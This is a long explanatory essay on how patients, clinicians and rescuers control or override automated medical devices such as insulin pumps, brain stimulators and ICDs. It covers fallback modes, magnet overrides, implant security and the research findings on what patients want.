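The algorithm also has to account for the doses users give themselves, or it will add insulin to a correction that is already complete. In Omnipod 5, the algorithm and the bolus calculator are separate regulated products, which Innolitics (2025) describes as functionally independent but digitally connected. They need that connection to share one count of the insulin still active in the body.

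Shared accounting can't stop someone from deliberately taking more insulin than the calculator suggests. But it does show the user that insulin is already working, which may be enough to dissuade someone who is just impatient.

### False carbohydrates

Some users get extra insulin by entering food they have not eaten. This works because a typical calculator subtracts insulin on board from the correction but not from the meal dose, since new food needs new insulin. Suppose glucose is again 250 mg/dL, but the full 2.8 units are already active, so the calculator recommends no correction. If a user who normally takes one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate enters 10 grams, the pump delivers another unit. Glucose would then end up at 60 instead of 110, although the algorithm could prevent part of the fall by cutting basal insulin.

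Nobody knows how common false carbohydrate entries are. *Does minimed 780G™ insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* (Atik-Altinok, Mansuroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared what 29 children and young adults in Turkey entered into their 780G pumps with what they wrote in three-day food diaries. After six months, they entered an average of 230 grams of carbohydrate a day but recorded eating 184. The researchers suspect that the extra 46 grams were false entries to bring down high glucose after a forgotten meal.

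They call this speculation, and some of the missing 46 grams may instead have been real snacks, since people often leave food out of diaries. The comparison with the period before automation is also doubtful. The paper describes the two figures as consistent in that period, but its table gives 119 grams announced and 187 recorded, which may be a misprint.

It is also unclear whether false entries help or harm. Investigators in Athens plan to enrol 40 children and adolescents who regularly make false entries on the 780G, in a trial described in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fake Carbs Practice With AID System*. Each participant will spend two weeks entering false carbohydrates and two weeks not doing so, in random order. The investigators expect no benefit but have not yet reported results.

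Users of the 780G probably make false entries because the pump gives them no honest way to ask for more insulin in automatic mode. When a device lets users report information but not choose doses, users who want a different dose have a reason to report false information. The false entries also make the record misleading, because a clinician who sees 230 grams of carbohydrate a day may give advice about meals the patient never ate.

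But some of these users may already have a suitable control that they aren't using. The 780G doses most aggressively when its target is 100 mg/dL and its active insulin time, which is how long the pump assumes a dose keeps working, is two hours. According to *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G*, only 962 of 10,204 young users (9.4%) had this combination. The Athens trial will use these settings for all participants, so it will test whether false entries add any benefit beyond them. If they don't, many users may need better settings more than they need another button.

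Users can still be tempted to enter false data even when they have a button for manual doses. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a 46-year-old German woman who used AndroidAPS, an open-source system that lets users give doses and change nearly every setting. When her insulin needs rose, she tried changing her whole profile, but that didn't work. So she entered false carbohydrates, after which "the Loop reacts a little more aggressively".

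She wanted the algorithm to deliver more insulin for a while, not just one extra dose. CamAPS FX, which uses the Cambridge algorithm, has a control for this called Boost. The user turns it on for a limited time, and the algorithm increases insulin delivery while still responding to the sensor. If glucose starts to fall, the algorithm can cut back, whereas nobody can take back a dose obtained by entering false carbohydrates. The record of meals also stays accurate, because the user doesn't have to invent a meal to get more insulin.

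### Systems that patients built themselves

Other people with diabetes built the whole system. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, a review of open-source insulin systems, they and their families had working versions years before any company sold one. The first ran on consumer hardware, and later ones, including AndroidAPS and Loop, ran on phones.

These users wanted to choose how much to hand over to the algorithm, and to change it if it didn't suit them. Early versions of OpenAPS required them to count carbohydrates and give doses at meals, and they soon asked for features that would reduce the rise in glucose after eating. The developers responded with two that gave the algorithm more to do. One delivers insulin earlier by giving frequent small doses and reducing the basal rate to compensate. The other helps the algorithm react faster when glucose rises and nobody has announced a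 meal.

That freedom includes changing settings on the advice of other users. An Australian woman in the menstrual-cycle study had long kept her correction factor at 5, presumably in millimoles per litre. Other women told her they had needed about 9, and when she tried that, her glucose curve became flat. The change would cut each correction dose by about 44%, since the dose is inversely proportional to the factor. The same advice could, however, leave someone else with too little insulin.

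Self-built systems are good evidence that commercial products were missing something, first automation and then better handling of meals. They are weaker evidence of what most patients want, because people willing to assemble a medical device from instructions probably enjoy adjusting it more than the average patient does. A control they find essential may confuse someone who only wants the pump to work.

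### The programmer for a brain stimulator

Patients with Medtronic's Percept implant carry a handset that looks like a phone and a small communicator that links it to the implant. Medtronic's *Percept™ PC Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) patient handbook* describes four main controls:

- An off button, which asks the patient to confirm, and an on button that restores the previous settings.
- A choice between "groups", which are complete programmes that the clinician has prepared.
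- Arrows that raise or lower stimulation separately for each side of the body. The clinician decides whether the patient gets these and how far they go, and a "revert" button restores the clinician's settings.
- Event buttons, such as "Took Medication", which store a note together with the current settings.

Pressing an event button such as "Took Medication" records a note for the clinician to look at later. It doesn't change the stimulation, whereas a meal announcement on an insulin pump changes the next dose. A patient who expects the implant to respond to the button will be disappointed.

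If the clinician has enabled adaptive stimulation, the app adds a button to pause it. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) stresses that pausing switches the current to a constant level programmed by the clinician, rather than turning stimulation off. A patient whose speech slurs whenever the algorithm raises the current can therefore pause it without losing treatment. Adaptive stimulation is unavailable while the implant is in MRI mode.

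Separating the two buttons matters because turning the stimulator off can be dangerous. Medtronic warns patients not to do so without first talking to their clinician, since symptoms may return and, for some people, cause a medical emergency. With only an off button, a patient bothered by the adaptive changes would have to put up with them or take that risk.

The patient must also be able to work the controls. The handset and communicator both need charging, and the patient may have to hold the communicator over the implant to turn stimulation off. Someone whose tremor or stiffness returns when stimulation stops might struggle to use a touchscreen to restart it. The FDA lists being unable to operate the patient's device as a reason not to implant the system, unless the person has someone to help.

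### How patients' wishes change

Before surgery, patients can only guess how much control they will want. Merner, Frazier and colleagues interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before they received a deep brain stimulator, and again three and six months after surgery (*Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2021). The patients rated, from 0 to 10, how much control they wanted over the settings and how much they felt they had over their lives.

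Patients felt more in control of their lives but wanted less control over the stimulator, although the researchers had expected both ratings to rise. The two changes were weakly correlated (−0.31), and neither was related to how much patients' movement had improved.

The researchers also sorted the comments of the 39 patients with complete interviews. Each patient could express more than one view, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

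| Control that patients said they wanted | Before surgery | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary control, including the settings | 48.7% | 51.2% | 30.8% |
| Control shared with the clinical team | 46.2% | 33.3% | 48.7% |
| None beyond on and off | 53.8% | 59.0% | 76.9% |

Many patients said they had come to trust the team's expertise, and some were afraid of harming themselves or breaking the stimulator. Before surgery, several had described an on-off switch as no control at all, but by the end of the study they felt it gave them primary control.

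These patients had constant stimulation and rarely turned it off. Merner and colleagues' results don't show whether patients would be as content to leave the settings to an algorithm, since many of them trusted a team they knew. Patients may also have judged the team more generously because they were taking part in its research. The follow-up was short, and most participants were white men. Still, the results are a good reason to ask patients again after some months which controls they want, instead of fixing the controls according to what they wanted before the operation.

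### Magnets for epilepsy implants

NeuroPace's *RNS® System Patient Manual* (2025) describes a much simpler control, a magnet that the patient can use in two ways. When a seizure is starting, for example, the patient can swipe the magnet over the implant while counting to three, which makes the implant store a recording of brain activity. The doctor can later review the recording and adjust how the implant detects seizures. As with Percept's event buttons, the swipe does not request treatment.

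Holding the magnet over the implant stops stimulation, and normal operation resumes when the patient takes the magnet away. A patient therefore cannot stop treatment and forget to restart it, and someone who drops the magnet during a seizure gets the stimulation back.

Patients should rarely need to stop the stimulation, because they normally can't feel it. The doctor can disable the stop function, and then the patient can only stop stimulation by asking the doctor to change the settings. NeuroPace gives no reason for this option. A doctor might use it for someone likely to stop treatment by accident, but a patient who feels pain from the stimulation would lose the only immediate way to stop it. Patients should know before the operation whether they will have this control.

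Patients with a vagus nerve stimulator, an older kind of epilepsy implant that stimulates a nerve in the neck at regular intervals, can also use a magnet to request more treatment. LivaNova's *VNS Therapy® Magnet* describes using it for extra stimulation when a seizure breaks through. Holding the magnet in place stops stimulation, as with the RNS System, and LivaNova mentions that some people tape it there. They then have to remember to remove it to restart stimulation. LivaNova also warns that frequent magnet use drains the battery and could injure the nerve, and advises patients who need it a lot to ask their doctor about changing the regular settings.

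## Letting clinicians and rescuers intervene while keeping attackers out

A magnet also stops an ICD's treatment, but a clinician or rescuer usually holds it, not the patient. While the magnet is close to the implant, most ICDs suspend shocks and the bursts of pacing that treat fast rhythms, but continue the ordinary pacing that supports a slow heartbeat. Removing the magnet restores full treatment, as with the RNS epilepsy implant.

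Operating teams use magnets because electrosurgery, which cuts tissue with a high-frequency current, produces electrical noise that an ICD can mistake for ventricular fibrillation. Without a magnet, the patient might be shocked during the operation. In an emergency, a magnet can stop an ICD from giving repeated, unnecessary shocks. Resuscitation Council UK's *Cardiovascular implanted electronic devices in people towards the end of life* recommends prompt access to emergency deactivation, and notes that only some parts of the country had policies for providing it. The guidance mainly concerns dying patients, for whom it recommends planned deactivation by a specialist if possible.

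Bystanders must not press the buttons on a wearable defibrillator, but the ICD magnet is meant for people other than the patient to use. Those people need to know how the patient's ICD responds to the magnet.

### How magnet responses differ

Gajendran, Contractor and colleagues compared five manufacturers' instructions in *Appropriate Delivery of Antitachyarrhythmia Therapy Despite Magnet Placement Over Implanted Cardioverter-Defibrillator* (2021). The position of the ring-shaped magnet matters.

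| Manufacturer | Where to put the magnet | Sound that confirms detection | Can a clinician disable the response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott | Off-centre, with the curve of the ring over the left or right side | None | Yes |
| Biotronik | Off-centre, with the hole slightly above the top of the implant | None | No |
| Boston Scientific | Over the middle, within 3 cm | A beep every second for as long as the ICD detects the magnet | Yes |
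| Medtronic | Directly over the implant | A continuous tone for up to 30 seconds | No |
| MicroPort | Over the middle | None | No |

If a clinician has turned off the magnet response on an Abbott or Boston Scientific ICD, even a correctly placed magnet will not stop the shocks. A clinician might do this for someone who works near strong magnets, but rescuers then lose their simplest way to override the device.

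Biotronik's ICDs resume treatment after eight hours even if the magnet is still in place. This protects the patient if someone forgets to remove it. In a very long operation, though, the team has to move the magnet at least a metre away for five minutes before it will suspend treatment again, and the ICD can deliver a shock during that time.

A magnet also doesn't protect every patient from electrical noise. An ICD may mistake the noise for normal heartbeats and withhold pacing, which can stop the heart of a patient who depends on pacing. Gajendran and colleagues therefore consider a magnet sufficient only for some patients who don't depend on pacing.

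### A shock despite the magnet

Gajendran and colleagues describe a 52-year-old man with severe heart failure who was about to have bowel surgery. Once he was asleep, the team centred a magnet over his Abbott ICD and taped it down. Before the first incision, he went into ventricular fibrillation and lost his pulse. The ICD shocked him back into a normal rhythm before the anaesthetists tried to remove the magnet.

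The tape had held, but according to its records, the ICD had detected the magnet six separate times and gone back to treating fast rhythms in between. Cardiologists and Abbott's technical staff concluded that the magnet was in the wrong place, since Abbott's instructions call for an off-centre position.

The mistake helped this patient. With a working magnet, he would have gone without the shock he needed until someone removed the magnet or used an external defibrillator. But if the operation had gone ahead, electrical noise during one of the gaps might have caused an inappropriate shock. The team believed they had turned the shocks off, but they had done so only intermittently, and because the ICD gave no tone, they had no easy way to find out.

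An override that people rely on should therefore confirm that it is working for as long as they need it. Medtronic's tone stops after 30 seconds whether or not the magnet has moved, so it can confirm only that the magnet was in the right place at the start. The magnet is at real risk of moving when the patient lies face down or on one side. Of the five manufacturers, only Boston Scientific provides continuous confirmation, through beeps that staff may need a stethoscope to hear in a noisy operating room.

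A specialist can instead turn off the shocks with a programmer, the external computer that changes an implant's settings, and check the result on its screen. Many hospitals cannot easily arrange this. Someone also has to turn the shocks back on afterwards, which is unnecessary with the magnet.

### A rescuer and a stranger may look the same

A magnet works without a password, so a stranger could use one too. The risk is small because the stranger would have to hold it against the patient's chest, could not use it to change the ICD's settings, and would lose all control by moving away. Denning, Borning and colleagues argue in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010) that most security systems for implants need not protect against someone with prolonged physical control of the patient, who could do harm in many other ways.

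Radio links removed this protection. By 2010, some implants could communicate with equipment up to five metres away. In 2008, researchers including some of Denning's co-authors had shown that an outsider could change one ICD's settings, make it deliver a shock or read private information. They considered the danger to patients low at the time, partly because that model's radio had a short range.

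Strong passwords on an implant would keep attackers out, but might also keep out a paramedic treating an unconscious patient far from home. *Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) describes this tension between security and the older aims of safety and usefulness. Both the rescuer and the attacker may be using equipment that the implant has never communicated with before.

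Designers have to decide what the implant should do when a password or other proof of identity is missing. If the patient wears a bracelet engraved with the password and loses it in a crash, rescuers cannot access the implant. Denning and colleagues describe an electronic wristband that restricts communication with the implant to authorised people while the patient wears it. Removing the wristband gives access to anyone with a device programmer. An attacker could remove it too, but a conscious patient would probably notice.

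### What patients preferred

Denning and colleagues showed mock-ups of eight systems to patients at a heart clinic in Boston. They analysed interviews with 13 people, whose average age was 68. Nine had pacemakers and four had ICDs. The table gives the answers of the 11 whose preferences the researchers could classify. Patients could choose more than one system, or none.

| System | How a rescuer gains access | Liked | Disliked | Would choose |
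|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password on a medical bracelet | Reads the password | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Visible tattoo of a barcode | Scans it | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Tattoo visible only in ultraviolet light | Finds and scans it | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Basic electronic wristband | Removes it | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Wristband that warns of magnets and calls an ambulance | Removes it | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Wristband with an extra function the patient picks | Removes it | 0 | 4 | 1 |
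| Implant that detects an emergency and opens access | Needs to do nothing special | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Reader that works only in contact with the patient | Holds it against the body | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody disliked the contact reader, which is the most like a magnet of the eight. Patients don't have to do anything day to day, and some liked that letting someone touch them with the reader implied consent, at least if they were awake. Others worried that a hospital might not have the reader.

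Participants' reactions to the wristbands show how much the patient's own benefit matters. All three wristbands had the same security function, but nobody liked the basic version, while five people liked the one that also called for help. Several disliked wearing a visible sign of illness, and one said that a medical bracelet would make her feel like an invalid. A Jewish participant associated the tattoos with concentration camps. Security specialists had often suggested tattoos to the researchers as a solution to lost passwords, so asking patients revealed an objection that a purely technical review could have missed.

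An implant that opens access when it detects an emergency seems well suited to an unconscious patient, because a rescuer needs only a programmer. Some patients objected strongly to the implant changing who had access without telling them. Others worried that it had no manual override if it failed to recognise the emergency. A sound or vibration would meet the first objection if the patient is awake, but an unconscious patient needs a record to consult later.

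No single system satisfied everyone. Offering the contact reader, the wristband that calls for help and the ultraviolet tattoo together would have given 9 of the 11 at least one option they liked. But rescuers would then have to work out which system each patient had, and the delay could outweigh the benefit of offering a choice.

These are the opinions of a few patients about devices they had never used. Ten of 12 weren't worried that someone might change their settings without permission, and seven of ten weren't worried that emergency staff might be unable to change them. One told the researchers, "Anybody that wants to get to me that bad, be my guest." Even so, seven of nine wanted better protection for future implants. Their specific objections are probably more useful to a designer than the exact votes.

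### What the FDA now asks for

Since March 2023, US law has required manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for dealing with security flaws discovered after sale, make software updates available and list the device's software components. The rules cover only new applications to market a device, so an older ICD that is still in someone's chest may never have had to meet them.

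The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026) adds detailed, non-binding recommendations. Devices should refuse anything their designers have not expressly permitted, and each user should have only the powers their role requires. Someone who steals a patient's login should not gain the clinician's power to change medication doses. The FDA also advises against using the same password on every device and storing master keys on a device. This is a strong argument against giving every ambulance crew the same emergency code, because a single leak would expose every patient whose implant accepted that code.

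The FDA's more promising suggestion for emergencies is that a device should require a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before it carries out an unauthenticated command that could cause harm. A clinician's programming device might also gain extra privileges through a very short-range signal that a home monitor across the room could not produce. Like the contact reader that nobody disliked, this approach uses closeness as evidence that the person is treating the patient. It would stop a distant attacker but not one standing beside the bed.

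Logs and alerts help against an attacker who does get close. The FDA recommends that devices log security events, such as login attempts and changed settings, and tell users about abnormal behaviour. Logs could also help in an emergency, when staff may need to act before anyone can verify who they are. If the log records the equipment used and the settings changed, a cardiologist can check afterwards whether the access was justified.

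Manufacturers must decide how a device should respond when it detects an attack. An ICD that shut down after a suspicious message could leave the patient without treatment, and an attacker could send such a message to shut it down. The FDA therefore tells manufacturers to weigh the benefits and risks before letting a security event affect normal operation.

### Unauthorised control of a brain implant

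Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*, consider what a patient loses when someone else takes control of a brain stimulator. They knew of no such attack on deep brain stimulation at the time, so they use three imaginary patients:

- Alex has Parkinson's disease, and an attacker turns off the stimulation that lets him move.
- Betty agreed to stimulation for severe anorexia and began to eat better. She now wants to stop because she sees anorexia as part of who she is, and her parents think about taking control of the implant.
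- Carl becomes hypersexual when his stimulator is on, so he uses it only at home. An attacker turns it on while he is in town, and he sexually harasses someone.

Alex loses what Pugh and colleagues call practical autonomy, the ability to carry out his plans. A patient can also lose it when someone starts stimulation she has refused, even if she moves better, because she may have decided that avoiding the stimulation matters more. An attack on a pacemaker could similarly disrupt a patient's plans.

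A brain stimulator can also affect decisional autonomy, meaning whether people decide according to their own desires and plans. Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own. On one view, Betty's new wish to eat is hers if she endorses it after reflection. On another, how the wish arose also matters, and she could reject it if her parents produced it without her permission. Pugh and colleagues don't choose between these views, but conclude that an unauthorised takeover might sometimes increase one kind of autonomy while violating another.

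That conclusion is plausible, but it gives Betty's parents little justification. A device that can change what someone wants may also make them approve of its use. Betty's approval afterwards is therefore weaker evidence than a decision she made beforehand about who could control the stimulator.

Carl's case also raises a different concern, freedom from domination. On this view, a person is less free if someone else could exercise arbitrary power over them, even if nobody ever does. If attacks were common and hard to detect, Carl could never be sure that his actions were his own. Read very broadly, this argument would also apply to his doctors, who can reprogram the implant, but a doctor who must ask permission, follow rules and leave a record does not have the same arbitrary power as an attacker.

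Consenting to an implant does not mean consenting to control by anyone who can access it. Pugh and colleagues point out that if a patient has authorised another person to control the device, that control is not brainjacking. If he agreed on the understanding that only he would control it, even a helpful intervention by someone else is hard to defend. Standing consent should therefore cover who may change the settings as well as what the algorithm may do. Patients may also need to be told about the risk of attack, particularly if it becomes more realistic.

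Prior consent can sometimes still apply after a patient loses competence. Pugh and colleagues cite a real patient whose stimulator relieved severe immobility but caused mania that doctors could not treat. While competent, he chose to continue stimulation in a psychiatric ward rather than spend the rest of his life in bed. They compare him to Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast to hear the Sirens safely.

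One paper ends by asking whether handing decisions to an algorithm with the patient's consent always respects autonomy more than a well-meaning takeover without consent. There is a good case that it does in ordinary adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS), since the patient has agreed to a known rule and can pause it. That case is weaker if the patient never understood the rule.

### Changing settings from a distance

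Authorised clinicians can now reprogram some implants without being in the same room as the patient. According to Citeline's *Abbott Launches NeuroSphere Virtual Clinic For Remote Neurostim Programming*, the FDA has approved a system that lets US doctors talk to patients and adjust their Abbott neurostimulators remotely. This could spare a person with Parkinson's disease a difficult journey, which matters when finding good settings takes many visits.

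Remote reprogramming seems less established for heart implants. Many ICD patients have home monitoring, but it does not let a clinic change the device's settings. DAIC's *FDA Approves Medtronic Cobalt and Crome ICD Portfolio* (2020) reported that clinicians could program Medtronic's new ICDs "from a physical distance", which might mean only from across a room. In another arrangement, a specialist uses the internet to operate an ordinary programming device beside the patient. A multicentre trial, *Remote interrogation and reprogramming of CIEDs* (2026), tested whether remote sessions are acceptably close to the usual standard, and its investigators presented early results in August.

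The choice of what to connect also determines what a network failure can damage. On 25 August 2026, Boston Scientific discovered unauthorised access to its internal systems. Its *Update on recent cybersecurity incident* (2026) reported no known effect on how its heart implants worked or on monitoring already in place. Clinicians could still read the implants with a programmer, but patients with new implants could not start remote monitoring until the company restored activation, which it announced two weeks later in *Cardiac Device Remote Monitoring Activation Capability Restored* (2026).

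The company also had to stop shipping products for a time, which meant the attack could affect patients without reaching any implant. People with working ICDs were protected because an ICD detects and treats abnormal rhythms without the manufacturer's network. Remote reprogramming should preserve this independence, so that losing the connection delays a change of settings but does not interrupt treatment.

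### Parents and carers

Parents often need to control a young child's insulin pump. ADCES's *t:connect* describes a phone app that a carer can use to give insulin doses from Tandem's t:slim X2 pump. The app can also stop or cancel a dose and share data with other people.

A carer can give a "remote" dose only from close by. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Caregiver Access to Bolus Delivery via Mobile App* explains that the pump pairs with only one phone, which must be near it. The carer must be an approved user of that phone and prove it with a passcode, face or fingerprint. A father can give a dose while his daughter is eating beside him, but not from his office while she is at school. Tandem's online data service cannot deliver doses either, and the company says that the service isn't a tool for remote monitoring.

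These restrictions protect the child from a distant attacker and from a classmate who picks up the phone. But a parent at work who learns of a problem also has to call someone at the school. This is often acceptable when the reading is high, because an adult near the child can check the sensor and ask about food before giving more insulin. A falling reading is more urgent, and a remote command to stop insulin would be safer than one to deliver it.

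Whoever keeps the phone has even more control over Tandem's smaller Mobi pump, which has no screen. The FDA describes the phone app as the pump's primary controller. If a parent takes the only paired phone to work, the adults at school lose the main way to control the pump.

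## Handling failures and returning control to the patient

A pump can lose contact with its sensor as easily as with a parent's phone. Sensors also wear out, tubing gets blocked and software fails, so the device needs a fallback mode to run in until a person takes over. That mode mostly determines how much time the person has.

### Leaving and re-entering automatic mode

The FDA's closed-loop guidance uses two terms for the handover. Entrance criteria are the information a controller needs about the patient, the device and the surroundings before automatic mode can begin. Exit criteria are the information the controller gives the user when automatic mode ends.

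In the guidance's example, a drug pump's sensor becomes disconnected, and the pump warns the user and continues at a preset rate. To take over safely, the user needs to know why the mode changed, how to fix the problem, what the patient's recent measurements were and how much of the drug the pump delivered while it was in control. The amount delivered is easy to overlook, but it matters because insulin still active in the body may already be enough to bring a high reading down.

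The FDA recommends that when automation resumes, the device prompt the user for any treatment given in the meantime, since a pump has no record of insulin injected with a pen.

Manufacturers should also allow for the user's reaction time, access to the controls and training, and test whether users can do what the fallback mode requires. A fallback mode that is safe for only a few minutes would suit an anaesthetist who is beside the patient and may respond within seconds, but not a person with diabetes, who may sleep through an alarm for hours.

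Tandem's Mobi insulin pump is an example of a bad handover. According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the Mobi, some versions of its software wrongly detected a fault in the motor that makes the pump vibrate. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the glucose sensor and the phone app, so users lost their readings just when they had to manage their glucose themselves. A real vibration fault would matter, because the pump uses vibration to alert its user, but it could have used its audible alerts to alert the user that it needed replacing. By 4 November 2025, Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for the larger t:slim X2 describes a similar problem, in which faulty speaker wiring could stop insulin delivery.

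### When the sensor signal disappears

The guidance is advisory, but insulin algorithms that command a connected pump must also meet a binding federal rule. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires manufacturers to show that therapy stays safe when communication is "interrupted, lost, or re-established after an interruption". Their tests must cover commands, malfunctions and blockages that occur while communication is down, and the controller must handle data outside the expected range. Manufacturers determine what safe therapy is, subject to the FDA's approval.

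Omnipod 5 meets the requirement with a limited version of automatic mode. According to the FDA's review, the pump enters it after 20 minutes without sensor data, or about four missed readings. It then delivers no more than the basal rate the user or clinician programmed. When a valid reading arrives, full automation resumes. The user doesn't have to do anything for either change, which makes this a good design for someone asleep.

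The cap makes sense because a pump without glucose readings cannot detect a low. But the programmed rate may be too high on a particular night. If it is 0.8 units an hour and the patient needs only 0.6 after a long hike, the pump could deliver 1.6 units too many over eight hours without a signal, enough to lower glucose from 130 mg/dL at bedtime to 50. An ordinary pump would do the same, but its user expects no help from an algorithm and may be more likely to check their glucose.

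### Commands that expire

OpenAPS, the open-source insulin system, runs its algorithm on a small computer separate from the pump, so the connection can fail right after any command. The reference design therefore makes commands temporary. The original OpenAPS algorithm, oref0, sets a basal rate for 30 minutes and recalculates it about every five minutes. If the commands stop, the last one expires and the pump returns to its normal schedule.

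Omnipod 5 has to detect that readings are missing before it changes mode, whereas with OpenAPS neither the pump nor the user has to detect anything. Because any command may be the last to get through, the OpenAPS algorithm also chooses each temporary rate to give the best chance of keeping glucose in range when followed by the normal schedule. If the data are missing or contradictory, it goes back to the normal schedule.

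Oref0 limits the temporary rate to the lowest of three values: the pump's own maximum, three times the highest scheduled rate of the day, and four times the current scheduled rate. If the pump's maximum is 4 units an hour, the highest scheduled rate is 1.0 and the current rate is 0.8, the limit is 3 units an hour. If the connection failed just after a command at that limit, the pump would deliver 1.5 units in the next half hour instead of the usual 0.4. The extra 1.1 units would lower glucose by 55 mg/dL, which a person who is awake can correct with sugar.

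Oref0 cannot give a bolus, a dose delivered all at once. Pumps limit the size of each bolus but generally not how often they give one, so a bug that repeated the command could deliver a lethal amount. Repeating a temporary basal command only makes the same rate last a little longer.

Expiry protects against a controller that stops sending commands, but not against one that keeps sending the wrong command. In the example, a bug that renewed the maximum rate all night would add 2.2 units an hour. OpenAPS argues that the patient can always make up for such an error by eating carbohydrate, but a sleeping patient can't. Expiry also has a drawback when the last command was to stop insulin because glucose was low, since the pump resumes basal delivery half an hour later whether or not glucose has recovered. Leaving insulin off until the connection returned would instead risk ketoacidosis.

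A later version, oref1, does give small boluses, which need many more checks to be safe. It reads the pump's history and the amount of insulin left in the reservoir, calculates the dose, then checks the reservoir and the pump's status again just before delivering it. It also sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to offset the dose if the expected rise in glucose doesn't come. Each bolus is at most a third of the insulin the patient appears to need, so even if two controllers dosed at almost the same moment, the patient would get no more than two thirds.

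Loop's temporary rates also last 30 minutes, according to LoopKit. For one older pump, AndroidAPS's *Accu-Chek Combo Tips for basic usage* suggests setting the "pump unreachable" alarm to 31 minutes. Users can then leave the phone on a desk briefly without setting off the alarm, which sounds only when the last temporary rate must have ended. Sparing users these alarms is worthwhile because lost connections are common. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, connection and communication problems made up 27% of the issues that users reported, more than any other kind.

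### When a brain signal becomes unusable

The obvious fallback for aDBS is the constant current that patients had before. A patient with Medtronic's implant can return to it by pausing adaptive mode, but the patient first has to realise that something is wrong.

The implant may keep following its rule, as it did in the Berlin patients whose current was stuck at its minimum or maximum. Under the two-threshold rule, noise that resembles beta power raises the current towards its maximum and a fading signal lowers it towards its minimum, unless the implant separately detects the fault. The limits the clinician sets on the current therefore act as fallback levels, which is another reason to choose a minimum that still controls symptoms when medication wears off. A patient whose current is too low will probably notice stiffness or tremor, but may blame the disease or a late dose of medication.

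### How automation affects the people supervising it

People who trust a device tend to check it less and get out of practice, the hazards that the FDA calls complacency and skill degradation. Someone who has not calculated a dose for three years may struggle when the pump fails. The FDA defines two other ways in which automation can make its users worse at supervising it:

- Automation bias is a tendency to believe information from an automated device without checking it. A pump user who feels ill may trust a normal reading and not do a finger-prick test.
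- Loss of situational awareness means knowing less about the state of the patient or the device because the device now makes the decisions. Many pump users couldn't say how much insulin they have had since lunch.

A better display can restore awareness of recent doses, but restoring a forgotten skill takes practice. The guidance does not estimate how common these errors are. It says they are hard to predict before people use a device in realistic conditions, and recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults and fallback modes.

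Even a controller that works perfectly can make clinicians less aware of a patient's condition, because keeping the measured variable normal can hide that the patient is getting worse. For example, as a patient's lungs fail, a ventilator that adjusts oxygen automatically might raise it from 30% to 70%. Blood oxygen stays at 95%, so the alarm for low blood oxygen never sounds. A nurse adjusting the oxygen by hand would notice having to turn it up repeatedly. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show how much treatment they are delivering and have delivered, with an alarm if necessary.

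In insulin delivery, this hidden change can also make the fallback mode unsafe. Suppose an infection doubles a patient's basal needs from 0.8 to 1.6 units an hour. The algorithm compensates, and glucose stays near 140 mg/dL. If the sensor then fails for eight hours overnight, a pump that returns to the programmed 0.8 units an hour delivers 6.4 units too few. If each unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the shortfall could in theory raise it by 320 mg/dL, and the patient would be at real risk of ketoacidosis.

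A leak can stay hidden in a similar way. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall* concerns Omnipod pods with a small tear in the tube just above the skin, which lets some insulin escape. Insulet, the manufacturer, had reported 24 serious injuries and no deaths by 20 May 2026. As glucose rises, the algorithm increases insulin delivery, which may make up for a small leak for a while. Omnipod 5 may eventually show an alert that it has restricted automatic delivery, but the FDA warns that a leak may not trigger one. The patient might notice wet skin or the smell of insulin. Otherwise the main clue is high glucose that does not respond to insulin, and by then the patient has been short of insulin for some time.

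No fallback mode helps here, because the pump has not detected a fault. In Omnipod 5's main trial, 240 people used the system for three months, and one developed ketoacidosis. The FDA's review attributes the case to a suspected failure at the site where insulin enters the body.

### Why users gave up on the MiniMed 670G

A device can also return control too often. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G was the first commercial system to both raise and lower basal insulin automatically. In a three-month trial in children aged 7 to 13, reported in *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, the system left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times a week per child, often because glucose had been high for a long time. The median child spent 80.6% of the time in automatic mode, which leaves about 33 hours a week outside it, or very roughly five and a half hours per exit.

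The trial went well by the usual safety measures, and no child had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis while using the system. But many people stop using such systems in ordinary life. *Closed-loop systems*, a review of users' experiences, cites studies in which 33% of adults had stopped within 12 months and 30% of children within six. Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020) reported that only about half of young users were still using automatic mode after six months. In a study described in the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019), nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped, mainly because of the system's technical demands.

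Besides alarms, users complained about sensor errors and the finger-prick tests needed to calibrate the sensor. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* adds trouble with insurance and supplies, discomfort from wearing the devices, and disappointment when glucose did not improve as much as people had hoped.

It makes sense for a pump to turn off automatic control after prolonged high glucose, since the tubing may be blocked and more insulin may not help. But the user then has to take over when glucose is especially hard to manage, perhaps at three in the morning. If this happens almost every day, some users will turn automation off for good and lose its protection on all the other nights. A strict exit rule can therefore leave users worse off overall, even if it prevents harm in each episode.

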